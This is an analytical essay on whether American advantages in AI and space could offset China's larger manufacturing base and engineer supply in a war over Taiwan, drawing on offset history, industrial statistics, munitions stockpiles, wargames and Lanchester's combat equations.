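# Whether AI and space can offset China's manufacturing and engineering advantage in a war with the United States

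## The argument and the war it is about

China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and trains far more engineers than the United States. In a war between them, China could probably replace lost ships, missiles and drones faster. American officials, investors and military analysts disagree about how to respond. Some argue that the United States cannot win by numbers and should rely on its lead in artificial intelligence and in space, meaning the rockets and satellites that let a military see, communicate and aim across an ocean.

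American planners used this idea twice during the Cold War, relying on technology to counter a larger Soviet army. They call it an offset, which is a combination of technology and ways of fighting meant to cancel an opponent's advantage in numbers at a cost the country can bear.

People seldom write the present argument out in full. Set down step by step, it runs like this:

1. China can outbuild the United States. Its industrial base (the factories, workers, suppliers and materials from which a country makes weapons) is larger, so in a long war it would replace losses faster.
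2. The United States cannot close that gap in time.
3. A smaller force can still win if each of its weapons does more, which analysts call a qualitative edge, or if it can destroy enemy weapons for much less than they cost to build.
4. AI and space can supply an edge of that kind, and a big enough one.
5. The edge lasts long enough to matter, although China will copy what it can.

A sceptic can accept all five and still argue that, if China will erase the edge within a few years, the edge helps only a country willing to strike first while it lasts.

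If China could not outbuild America, or if America could catch up in time, the United States might still want better AI and more satellites, but its safety would not depend on them. The other three premises support the proposed remedy, and if any of them is false, the United States still has the problem but cannot rely on this remedy to solve it. Phrases such as "in time" and "long enough" also mean very little until someone specifies which war they refer to.

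### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, gave a stark version of the first half of the argument in February 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Patel's co-host John Collison that without breakthrough innovations in the United States, "China will utterly dominate". He was talking about industry, not war. China has four times America's population, and Musk thinks its workers also put in more effort, so America "can't win on the human front" and has to try with humanoid robots. Patel pointed out that building a million robots takes the manufacturing capacity that the robots are supposed to provide, and that China has more of it. Musk replied that a small number of robots could fairly soon be helping to build the rest. He gave no date, and he has a financial interest in selling both robots and rockets.

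In June 2026, a week after SpaceX first sold shares to the public, a Semafor columnist responded to the same worry by advising America to stop chasing the industries it has lost and put its capital and appetite for risk into space and AI. The columnist considered shipbuilding gone for good and thought catching up in other industries would be ruinously expensive. The column cites an estimate from the investment bank William Blair that breaking China's monopoly on rare earths alone would take $360 billion to $450 billion of worldwide investment by 2030.

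This argument is also about economic rivalry, and it needs adjusting before it applies to war. A shipyard that cannot compete on price can still build warships if a government pays it to, so a country that loses a commercial industry may still be able to arm itself. Leading the world in rockets and AI models does not by itself give a country weapons that can sink a landing ship.

The versions of the argument that are about war are in policy papers. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chairs, published a plan called Offset-X in 2022. In the revised plan, *Offset-X Evolved*, Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) consider four strategies. They think that supremacy over all rivals at once is no longer possible, that the ability to overpower any single rival ("overmatch") is out of reach, and that withdrawal from the world is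 dangerous. That leaves an offset, which they present as an alternative to matching China "ship-for-ship or missile-for-missile". They would have the armed forces spread sensors everywhere, including in orbit, use AI to turn the data into decisions faster than a human staff can, and carry out many of their strikes with swarms of cheap autonomous machines.

Although the report is a work of advocacy, it opens with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027 in which much of this technology works and America still loses. Thousands of cheap American drones, stationed in advance, disrupt the Chinese landing as intended. Tens of thousands of drones are lost in the first days. American factories are only beginning to make replacements, while Chinese manufacturers, which have dominated the world drone market for years, sharply increase production. The story is not evidence about what would happen in 2027,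 but it shows that some of the offset's keenest supporters believe the new weapons would run out and factories would then matter a great deal. Lyons and colleagues therefore ask for a drone industry that can expand very fast in wartime. They accept that China can outbuild America today but reject the idea that this is permanent. They also concede that many new technologies "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages", which counts against the last of the five premises.

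The White House makes a more guarded version of the argument in its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), released on 18 August 2026. It is the first document with that title since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Its three battlefield priorities are undersea warfare, space, and AI with autonomy. The goal is "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but a "competitive advantage" in AI, which is a lower bar. The strategy calls for a mixture of advanced and cheap systems, because a few very advanced systems may sometimes defeat the cheap ones that an adversary fields at scale, while at other times a cheap counter is better. It also calls for avoiding technological contests in which a capable rival can answer American moves with less effort. That is a fair test of the AI-and-space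 argument, and the result depends on how easily China can match American advances.

Paul Scharre, executive director of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the leading sceptic of this argument. In his 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Losing the War of the Future", he argues that the United States once had major leads in stealth and precision weapons but will not gain a similar lead from drones and AI, because they spread too quickly. If he is right, the fourth step of the argument is wrong.

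Seth Jones, who heads the defence and security department at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), agrees in *The Next Offset* (2025) that China has advantages in mass and scale and that America needs an offset, but he denies that a list of technologies amounts to one. He points out that British engineers built the tank, but German officers worked out how to win campaigns with it. Technology has to serve an operational concept, a plan for how forces will fight to solve a particular military problem, and Jones thinks excitement over autonomy and AI has crowded out the work of writing one.

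### Taiwan

Jones focuses on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, and most American analysts have the same war in mind. The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop. Lyons and colleagues consider overmatch unattainable. The strategy cited Taiwan's semiconductor industry and, above all, its position, which splits Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* observes that the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, released a few weeks later, never mentions Taiwan directly. That document refers to a strong defence along the first island chain.

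That chain runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and encloses China's coastal seas. A second chain, which includes Guam, lies farther out. Distance heavily favours China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so Chinese aircraft and missiles can join the battle from bases at home. Kadena, the big American air base on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is roughly 650 kilometres from Taipei, Guam is about 2,700 and Hawaii is more than 8,000.

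Few American bases are close enough to matter on the first day of a war, and China can hit the ones that are. Lyons and colleagues consider the airfields and supply hubs on both Okinawa and Guam vulnerable. China's DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships, has a range of nearly 1,000 miles according to Jones, which pushes aircraft carriers back as well. Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines might help the United States, but not all of them have promised to. The odds improve for the United States beyond the first island chain, where Jones expects Chinese forces to struggle with supply and inexperience. The Chinese navy also still has trouble finding American submarines on either side of the chain.

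To invade, China would first have to transport a huge force, which Jones estimates at hundreds of thousands of soldiers. They would cross in amphibious ships, landing craft, civilian car ferries, helicopters and transport planes, supported by thousands of missiles, rockets and drones. The first wave would have to seize a foothold and hold it until the rest arrived. Jones expects the opening phase to include a blockade and attacks on computer networks and satellites. China could also blockade the island without invading, to try to force a settlement. The island imports almost all its fuel, and American commanders would have no invasion fleet to sink.

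The American answer is denial, which means making an attack fail, or convincing the attacker beforehand that it will, rather than threatening punishment afterwards. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, made the case for it in his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the new defence strategy adopts his approach. Denial helps the AI-and-space argument because it shrinks the task. The United States would have to destroy enough of the transport, soon enough, for the landing to collapse, but it would not have to outnumber China's armed forces or beat them everywhere. An advantage in AI and space might be enough for that even if it were too small to win a general war against China.

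How much the factories count depends on how long the fighting lasts. Let S be the stock of weapons a side has within reach on the first day, weighted for quality, and let r be what it adds each month. After t months that side has had S + rt to fight with. If the United States starts ahead but builds more slowly, China draws level after

t = (S<sub>US</sub> − S<sub>China</sub>) / (r<sub>China</sub> − r<sub>US</sub>) months.

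Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States starts with a stock of 3,000 and adds 100 a month, while China starts with 2,000 and adds 300 a month. The two totals are equal after five months. After two years, China has had 9,200 and the United States 5,400. This calculation leaves out combat losses and attacks on factories, either of which could move the crossing date a long way. It is still enough to explain why people who picture wars of different lengths disagree about whether technology can compensate for China's manufacturing advantage.

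The outcome of a three-week war depends on what is already in place, such as submarines on station, full magazines, satellites that can find the invasion fleet, and commanders who can decide quickly. Jones thinks American forces would have to act within hours or days to stop China from completing its conquest. AI and space seem most useful in a war this short. In a two-year war, the initial stocks would run out long before the end, and Lyons and colleagues hold that what a country can build during the war matters as much as what it had at the start.

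Commanders hope to use the opening phase of a war to prepare for the rest of it. Jones quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who as head of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make Chinese forces miserable for a month, "which buys me the time for the rest of everything". How useful that month would be depends on what the United States can bring to the fight by the end of it.

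Chinese planners have also envisioned a short war. According to CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), they studied the American destruction of Iraq's army in 1991 and concluded that they must strike hard at the outset, because they could hardly regain the initiative from such an opponent once they had lost it. But the side that loses the first month can keep fighting. If denial succeeds and Beijing does not accept the result, the United States will face a long war, where China's advantage is greatest.

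### The three earlier offsets

Supporters of a new offset rely on the record of earlier ones. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops in Europe as the United States and its allies. President Eisenhower believed that matching them would damage the American economy, so his New Look policy put money into nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles to deliver them. His administration threatened massive retaliation against the Soviet Union and planned to use smaller nuclear weapons on Soviet troops, even inside West Germany. The policy depended on a nuclear lead. By the early 1970s the Soviet arsenal was as powerful as the American one, and a threat to use nuclear weapons early in a war had become hard to believe.

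Soviet conventional forces still outnumbered NATO's in Central Europe, by about three to one on Jones's figures, and they would have attacked in waves. Harold Brown, the defense secretary from 1977, and William Perry, his research chief, set out to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. That meant finding tanks 30 to 50 kilometres behind the front and hitting them without nuclear weapons. A programme called Assault Breaker linked an airborne radar, a ground station that turned the radar's data into targets, and missiles that scattered guided anti-tank munitions. It worked in a small demonstration in 1982. Brown explained the wider effort, now known as the second offset, by saying that America is "better at technology than we are at mass", as CNAS quotes him. The effort produced stealth aircraft, precision bombs and the GPS satellites.

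The offset certainly alarmed the Soviet leadership. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the balance was "at the moment not in our favor". But as Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either of the Cold War offsets. Peace in Europe is consistent both with their success and with Moscow never having meant to attack. The rout of Iraq in 1991 showed how strong the new weapons were against an army trained in Soviet doctrine, but not that they would offset a rival's advantage in factories, because Iraq had no such advantage.

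CNAS puts the Soviet economy at its height at roughly 40 percent of the size of the American one. China's had reached about 63 percent by 2017 at market exchange rates, and had been larger than America's since 2014 after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. In the Cold War, the United States was the richer side, and Eisenhower chose technology because it was cheaper than a bigger army. In the present argument, technology has to make up for a smaller American industrial base, and the Cold War offers no precedent for that, successful or otherwise.

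The third offset began in 2014 under Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary. China and Russia had by then built their own precision missiles and sensor networks, and Work looked to AI, autonomous vehicles and new ways of organising forces to restore the American lead. Gentile and colleagues note that he was concerned with the long-range missiles and air defences that could keep American forces out of a region altogether, not with an advantage in numbers. Jones goes further and says "there was no actual offset", since neither rival yet had a significant military advantage to cancel. The United States spent $647.8 billion on defence in 2014, against $182.1 billion for China and $84.7 billion for Russia. Jones considers Work's initiative a decade early, and argues that China now has the mass around the Taiwan Strait that an offset is meant to counter.

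In Jones's own concept, American forces would directly attack the ships, landing craft, helicopters and transport planes carrying the invasion, and the Pentagon would buy what that job requires. The first priority is submarines and cheap underwater drones, followed by much larger quantities of long-range missiles and aerial drones, then stealth bombers that can fly from bases beyond the reach of China's ballistic missiles. Aircraft carriers, destroyers and heavy tanks matter less. AI and space play a supporting role by helping commanders run the battle and blind Chinese sensors. The concept leaves open the hard decision of whether to strike targets while they are still in ports and airfields on the Chinese mainland, where many would start out, because doing so risks a much larger war. It also uses up missiles quickly. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Jones rates as effective against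 Chinese ships, costs more than $3 million apiece, and the United States does not have enough of them.

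## China's advantage in factories and engineers

The shortage of anti-ship missiles is part of a larger imbalance between the two countries' industrial bases. The size of China's lead depends on whether one compares shares of world manufacturing, capacity in the industries a war would draw on, the weapons each country's forces receive each year, or the supply of engineers. It is less than two to one on some of these measures and more than two hundred to one on others.

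### Factories and shipyards

China accounted for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing value added in 2025, according to *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua. Value added is what factories earn from their goods minus what they pay for materials and parts. *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, a page from the logistics software company Cargoson, puts the 2024 shares at 27.7 percent for China and 17.3 percent for the United States. In 2005 the shares were 9.5 and 21.8 percent. By this measure, China's manufacturing sector was about 1.6 times the size of America's in 2024. The gap in physical goods is probably wider, because value added is measured in dollars and many products cost less in China. But the statistic gives equal weight to goods that matter in a war, such as explosives, and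 goods that matter less, such as furniture.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) projected in 2024 that China would have 45 percent of world industrial production by 2030, and the United States 11 percent. This often-quoted projection looks too high. In Cargoson's figures, China's share rose by about one percentage point a year between 2005 and 2024, and it would now have to rise by about three points a year to reach 45 percent by 2030. UNIDO may, however, have measured output somewhat differently.

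The most quoted figure is that China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity. It comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated online in July 2023. The slide puts Chinese yards' capacity at about 23.25 million tons and American yards' at less than 100,000. The Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine, according to *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023). A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the analysts had used public sources to provide "context and trends" and had not thoroughly studied China's commercial yards. Trevithick could not establish how much American commercial capacity they had counted.

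China's 232-to-one lead in shipbuilding capacity, even if accurate, mostly reflects cargo ships. The slide uses gross tonnage, which measures a ship's internal volume, so a yard that builds huge, simple bulk carriers scores far higher than one that spends years on a submarine. The same slide put China's fleet at 355 warships and major support ships in 2020, against 296 for the United States, and projected 475 against 305 to 317 by 2035. The Navy's own projection therefore gives China a fleet lead of only about three to two, and American warships are larger on average.

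China's lead in commercial shipbuilding has grown since then. Chinese yards completed 58.05 million deadweight tons in the first nine months of 2026, about 50 percent more than a year earlier, and took 81.8 percent of the world's new orders, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *Shipbuilding industry is defined by both competition and cooperation* (2026). Adjusted for the work each type of ship requires, China's share of the world order book is still 64 percent, compared with 19 percent for South Korea and 6 percent for Japan, according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO in MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026).

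Many of the Chinese yards that build these ships also build warships. Funaiole and Hart note in *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* that foreign companies buy 75 percent of the ships from China's dual-use yards. Many of those companies come from countries allied with the United States, and their money and technology help support the Chinese navy's suppliers. In a war, Beijing could take over docks, steel and workers that foreign customers had been paying for. It would have to displace existing orders, which amount to about 4.2 years of work for Chinese yards at their recent peak rate.

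New warships would probably be the least important result, because a large modern warship takes years to build and few started after the war began would be ready in time to fight. Repairs would probably matter more. According to the Navy's slide, China has more than 50 dry docks that could physically hold an aircraft carrier, so it could return many damaged ships to service. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the US Navy had not had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War.

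The United States would also have to supply its forces across the Pacific. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes logistics as the weakest part of the American position. It reports that the average ship in the government's Ready Reserve Force, which carries military cargo in an emergency, is over 45 years old. China's shipbuilding industry, meanwhile, is strongest in cargo ships.

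### Drones, batteries and rare earths

The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. A million a year would be about a quarter of what Ukraine was already making.

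The Pentagon also has a $1.1 billion programme called Drone Dominance. When it launched in late 2025, officials planned to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028, about as many as Ukraine was making in a month. In CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, Seth Jones uses Ukraine as one guide to what a long war in the Pacific would require, and concludes that the United States and Taiwan need hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, or more. He calls this goal "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap weapons accurate enough to aim individually.

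These totals combine very different kinds of drones. Most of Ukraine's are small and carry an explosive a few kilometres, or a few tens of kilometres at most. They would be useful to Taiwanese troops defending a beach, but they cannot cross the Taiwan Strait or reach Taiwan from Guam. The LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American forces used against Iran, flies much farther and costs about $35,000. The United States needs many more drones with enough range to reach the fighting, but it does not need to match China's output of small quadcopters. Both kinds depend on some of the same parts.

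China's position is strongest in those parts. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries, refines about 90 percent of the rare earths that go into magnets, and makes about 94 percent of the strongest type of permanent magnet. Electric motors and the mechanisms that move a missile's fins need these magnets. An American company can assemble drones in Ohio and still depend on Chinese suppliers, who could stop shipments before a war began. Stockpiles would help for a while, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Driscoll told Reuters that making the motors, sensors, batteries and circuit boards in the United States was a priority.

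### What the armed forces receive

The gap in finished weapons is narrower, and in some categories the United States is ahead. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35 stealth fighters in 2025, although many went to allies. China builds 100 to 120 J-20s, its main stealth fighter, a year, according to outside estimates. The United States also has better submarines, but it builds only about 1.2 Virginia-class attack submarines a year. The target is two, and Jones wants three.

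China's fleet is newer than America's. About 70 percent of its warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25 percent of America's, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*. Newer ships are not necessarily better, but US naval intelligence judged in 2020 that Chinese ships were increasingly comparable in quality to American ones.

Missiles matter more than any of these in the opening weeks of a war over Taiwan. *The Arsenal of Democracy* says China has thousands of precision missiles and factories that can quickly make thousands more. It estimates that the United States has fewer than 3,000 Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missiles (JASSMs), which aircraft fire at targets on land, and about 400 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs). These estimates come from open sources because the Pentagon keeps the real numbers secret. The war with Iran has since used up some of the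 JASSMs. China does not publish its missile output either, and nobody has seen its factories run at a wartime pace. The claim that they can expand quickly is based on two things: China designed them with spare capacity and more than one source for important parts, and the state has the power to redirect civilian industry.

### Engineers

A country also needs engineers to design weapons, work out how to make them cheaply and fix production lines when they stop. In 2022, Chinese universities awarded roughly 1.5 million bachelor's degrees in engineering, about a third of all their bachelor's degrees, according to the education ministry. American universities awarded about 120,000, according to the US National Center for Education Statistics. The Chinese figure includes computer science and the American one does not. If about 110,000 American computer science degrees are added, China's lead is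 between six and seven to one, and its population is about four times as large.

In the mid-2000s American politicians and newspapers repeated a badly wrong claim that China produced 600,000 engineers a year and the United States 70,000. *Getting the Numbers Right* (2008), by Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University, found that the Chinese total included people with two- or three-year qualifications, and that some provinces may have counted motor mechanics as engineers. Counting only four-year degrees, and including computing for both countries, the paper put the totals at about 350,000 for China and 137,000 for the United States. China has expanded its universities enormously since then, so its lead is now real, but its engineering degrees still range from world-class training to weak provincial courses.

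Doctorates give a better idea of who can do research. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that China would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. The ratio is more than three to one if foreign students at American universities are excluded. Many of those students come from China, and many stay in America after they graduate, so excluding them all understates how many researchers the United States gains. The team also found that about 45 percent of China's doctoral graduates came from its most elite universities, so the growth did not come only from weak institutions.

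These statistics all omit the workers an arms factory is most likely to run short of. American shipyards need welders, pipefitters and electricians. In 2023 Carlos Del Toro, then secretary of the Navy, complained that with unemployment below 4 percent, yards were competing with restaurants for workers. China has more people with experience in mass production because its manufacturing sector is larger. Training more engineers takes most of a decade, and they can learn to run a factory only through years on the job. Some American planners hope that AI and robots will do part of this work.

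### Stockpiles first, factories later

CSIS has run several wargames of a Taiwan conflict, in which experts play the two sides and rules determine the result of each attack. American forces used up some types of long-range missile within the first week, and Taiwan had no anti-ship cruise missiles left by the end of it. According to Jones's summary of the results, the United States fired hundreds of LRASMs and thousands of the longer-range JASSM in those seven days.

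In wargames, the United States could run out of missiles and still win. CSIS ran its best-known game 24 times for a 2023 report, and in most runs American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces defeated the landing, though they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Players ran out of missiles because they fired them at the invasion fleet. *The Arsenal of Democracy* also judges from the best public wargames that the United States would probably win a large war with China today, with heavy losses. A wargame's outcome depends on its designers' assumptions about how often missiles hit and how well defences work, so it cannot predict who would win. Wargames are better evidence that stocks would run down fast, because that result depends only on heavy use and small stocks.

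The United States would be slow to replace the missiles it fired. Jones estimates that a Tomahawk cruise missile takes around three years to produce, so one the Pentagon ordered on the first day of a war would arrive about three years into it. The JASSM takes about as long, as does the SM-6, which ships can fire at aircraft, missiles or other ships. The latest Patriot interceptor takes more than two years, and the SM-3 IIA, which shoots down ballistic missiles, takes more than four.

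Missiles already on order would keep arriving in the meantime. In the earlier calculation, r was the number of weapons a side added each month. Because of lead times, for the first two or three years America's r would mostly reflect what Congress had paid for in peacetime. Factories could shorten the three-year lead time by working through the night and skipping some paperwork, but only until they ran out of rocket motors or seekers (the sensors that guide a missile onto its target), both of which few companies make.

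To raise r further, the United States would need bigger factories. Jones estimates that new investment in a plant takes 18 to 24 months to meet a surge in demand. Managers can order parts during construction, so the two delays partly overlap. Even so, a decision to expand after the war starts would help little in the first two years of fighting.

The Pentagon could have afforded many more LRASMs. At about $3 million each, America's whole stock of 400 cost about $1.2 billion, roughly a quarter of the price of one Virginia-class submarine. A bigger obstacle than money was that for years the Pentagon bought missiles in small, unpredictable batches, so suppliers had no reason to pay for machines that might stand idle.

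Converting civilian industry to weapons production takes time in any country. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 but did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. China would also need time to convert civilian factories to missile production, but it has more of them than the United States and has prepared some for the purpose. This advantage would matter more the longer the war lasted.

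### Could the United States catch up?

The Pentagon has begun asking carmakers for help again. On 24 November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were in talks with General Motors, Ford, the Canadian parts maker Magna and other manufacturers about mass-producing drones, according to *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The carmakers would supply motors, sensors and other parts, and drone companies would assemble them. Earlier in 2026, GM sent Lockheed Martin missile housings for the Patriot. Nobody has signed a drone deal, and the executives' reactions have been mixed.

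*Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to buy millions of drones in the coming years, and that defence officials have concluded that American drone companies, many of them small, lack manufacturing experience. Carmakers have that experience but no obvious reason to use it to build drones. Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese international relations scholar, points out that carmakers are fighting for survival in the electric car market, and that the Pentagon's promises may not outlast the 2028 presidential election. Zhang's commentary first appeared in a state-affiliated newspaper and is summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026). Zhang has good reason to emphasise American weakness, but Jones makes much the same point about weapons suppliers, which will not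 invest without multi-year contracts.

Missile production is further along. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its output of the latest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. The next month RTX, which makes the Tomahawk, agreed to raise production to more than 1,000 a year. If Congress pays for these agreements and rocket motor makers can keep up, the United States would have far larger stocks in the early 2030s than it has now. *The Arsenal of Democracy* argues that the country could restore the balance without doubling its defence budget if it put the money into a few industries, above all missiles, drones and submarines.

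The premise that America cannot close the gap in time is therefore true of shipyards and overall manufacturing output, where the United States will not match China in any period that matters to military planners. It is also true of missiles for a war in the next two or three years, because most of those America will have by then are already on order. The premise is unproven for a war in the 2030s. America has the money to make several thousand more anti-ship missiles and does not need a steel industry like China's to do it. But it may not have the political will to keep paying for them through several elections, and it has a poor record of doing so.

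An offset built on AI and space would still need factories. *The Arsenal of Democracy* argues that America's problem is less that it has lost its technological edge than that it can't field its technology in quantity. American commanders would need enough scouting drones to lose thousands and still be able to see the enemy.

### Why the numbers might matter less

America would probably not fight alone. According to Cargoson, the United States, the European Union and Japan together had 38.6 percent of world manufacturing in 2024, about 1.4 times China's share. South Korea and Japan together hold a quarter of the world's shipbuilding orders. Their yards have less than two years of work booked, a shorter backlog than Chinese yards have, so they could make room for military work sooner.

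Adding up national totals assumes that all the allies would join in and that their factories could make the right things, but European car plants do not make anti-ship missiles. Japanese and South Korean shipyards are within reach of Chinese missiles, and American law has long barred the Navy from buying foreign-built warships unless the president makes an exception. Japan already makes Patriot interceptors under licence, but when Washington wanted more of them in 2024, Reuters found that a shortage of seekers from Boeing was holding back production. Adding assembly lines does not raise output when they all depend on the same scarce part. Allied production could still be a large advantage in the 2030s if governments agree now on who will make what and find new suppliers for the scarce parts, but otherwise it would arrive late in a war.

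Another argument, based on denial, is that a defender need not match an invader ship for ship. Several hundred good missiles in the right place might sink enough transport ships to stop an invasion, however many ships Shanghai's yards can build. This argument is strong for the first weeks of a war, and the wargames support it.

It covers only part of what the United States would be doing. While attacking a fleet, American forces would also be defending bases in Japan and Guam against Chinese missiles and drones, and China would choose how many to send. Cheap weapons also don't help Taiwan until they are delivered, and the island is still waiting for about $32 billion of American arms it has agreed to buy, including anti-ship missiles and drones. If China chose a blockade, or built a second invasion fleet after losing the first, the defenders would have to replace the weapons they had used.

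Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who led American forces in the Pacific and later served as director of national intelligence, argues in "The Mirage of China's Military Edge" that comparisons like these overrate China. He cites the inexperience of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its weakness against submarines. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. An invasion of Taiwan would be one of the hardest operations any military has tried, and Chinese officers would have to learn how to carry it out during the fighting.

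China's inexperience is a good reason not to judge the two navies by ship counts alone, but its effect on a war is hard to predict. No American sailor now serving has fought a navy of China's size either, and inexperienced armies do learn. Russia's forces blundered badly when they invaded Ukraine in 2022, but they adapted over the following years, partly because factories and recruiters kept replacing their losses. Inexperience could ruin a Chinese invasion in a short war, but in a long one China's factories would give its commanders time to improve.

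The evidence on submarines is firmer. The PLA still struggles to find American submarines, which devastated its landing ships, escorts and supply vessels in repeated CSIS wargames. The United States already has this qualitative edge, and it did not come from AI. But the fleet is small and hard to keep ready. In November 2022, 18 of the Navy's 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it. Jones expects the Navy to lose some in the shallow water of the strait, and the survivors would have to leave the battle to reload at ports such as Yokosuka in Japan, which Chinese missiles can reach. Each Virginia-class boat costs about $4.5 billion, and American yards currently deliver one every ten months.

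## How large an edge would have to be

In his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force's weapons must be for it to beat a larger one. His mathematics fits any battle in which both sides can see individual targets and shoot at them, and military analysts still use it as a rough guide.

### Lanchester's two laws

Let N<sub>US</sub> and N<sub>China</sub> be the number of units each side has in the fight, and let k<sub>US</sub> and k<sub>China</sub> be the number of enemy units that one unit destroys in a day. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, then

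dN<sub>US</sub>/dt = −k<sub>China</sub> × N<sub>China</sub>

dN<sub>China</sub>/dt = −k<sub>US</sub> × N<sub>US</sub>

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective they are. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time, and integrating what remains shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

k<sub>US</sub> × N<sub>US</sub>² − k<sub>China</sub> × N<sub>China</sub>²

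If this is positive, China runs out of units first, and if it is negative, the United States does. At zero the two sides wipe each other out, so the United States breaks even when

k<sub>US</sub> / k<sub>China</sub> = (N<sub>China</sub> / N<sub>US</sub>)²

This is the square law. Numbers count twice because extra units add firepower and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

If 100 American units face 300 Chinese ones, each American unit has to be nine times as effective as a Chinese one for the Americans to fight to a draw. If they are only three times as effective, they lose all 100 units and destroy about 55. At ten times as effective, they win with about 32 left. Lanchester's own example, which the economist Thayer Watkins recounts, was a machine gunner with the firepower of 16 riflemen. An army would need 250 such gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, even though 63 would match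 their total firepower.

The result depends on every unit being able to fire at any enemy. *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* contrasts this with early sword fighting, a series of single duels in which extra swordsmen helped less because they had to wait their turn. Numbers are also not squared when gunners fire into an area without seeing what is in it. The more units the enemy has there, the more of them a shell will hit, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. Under this linear law, k<sub>US</sub> × N<sub>US</sub> − k<sub>China</sub> × N<sub>China</sub> stays constant, so a side facing three times its numbers needs each unit to be three times as effective.

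According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), the square law applies when gunners know where their targets are and can switch to a new one after each kill, and the linear law applies when they know only the general area. A smaller force therefore gains a great deal by being hard to see.

The US Navy projects that China will have about one and a half times as many warships as the United States in 2035. Under the square law, American ships would have to be 2.25 times as effective as Chinese ones to offset that, which seems possible. If China could turn its whole 232-to-one lead in shipbuilding capacity into warships, each American ship would have to be nearly 54,000 times as effective, which is impossible. The edge America needs depends heavily on how much of its industry China can turn into weapons before the war ends.

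The square law also puts expensive weapons at a disadvantage. If two sides have the same budget and one buys a weapon that costs ten times as much as the other's, it gets a tenth as many. To match the other side, each weapon must then be a hundred times as effective under the square law, compared with ten times under the linear law.

### Replacing losses

Lanchester's basic equations describe two forces that receive no reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out. That is reasonable for an air battle lasting an afternoon, but not for a war lasting two years. To include production, add each side's monthly output, r, to its equation, and write S for the stock it starts with. The break-even edge becomes

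k<sub>US</sub> / k<sub>China</sub> = [(S<sub>China</sub> + r<sub>China</sub>T) / (S<sub>US</sub> + r<sub>US</sub>T)]²

This is the square law again, with T months of production added to each side's stock. T is the time two evenly matched forces without replacements would each take to shrink to about 37 percent of their original size, so it is longer when the fighting uses up forces more slowly. It equals 1/√(k<sub>US</sub> × k<sub>China</sub>), with both rates now per month.

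In the earlier invented example, the United States starts with 3,000 weapons and adds 100 a month, while China starts with 2,000 and adds 300. If the fighting is very intense and T is one month, the United States breaks even with weapons only 0.55 times as effective as China's. If T is five months, its weapons must be as effective as China's, and if T is 24 months, they must be 2.9 times as effective. As T grows, starting stocks matter less, and the required edge approaches a factor of nine, the square of China's three-to-one lead in production.

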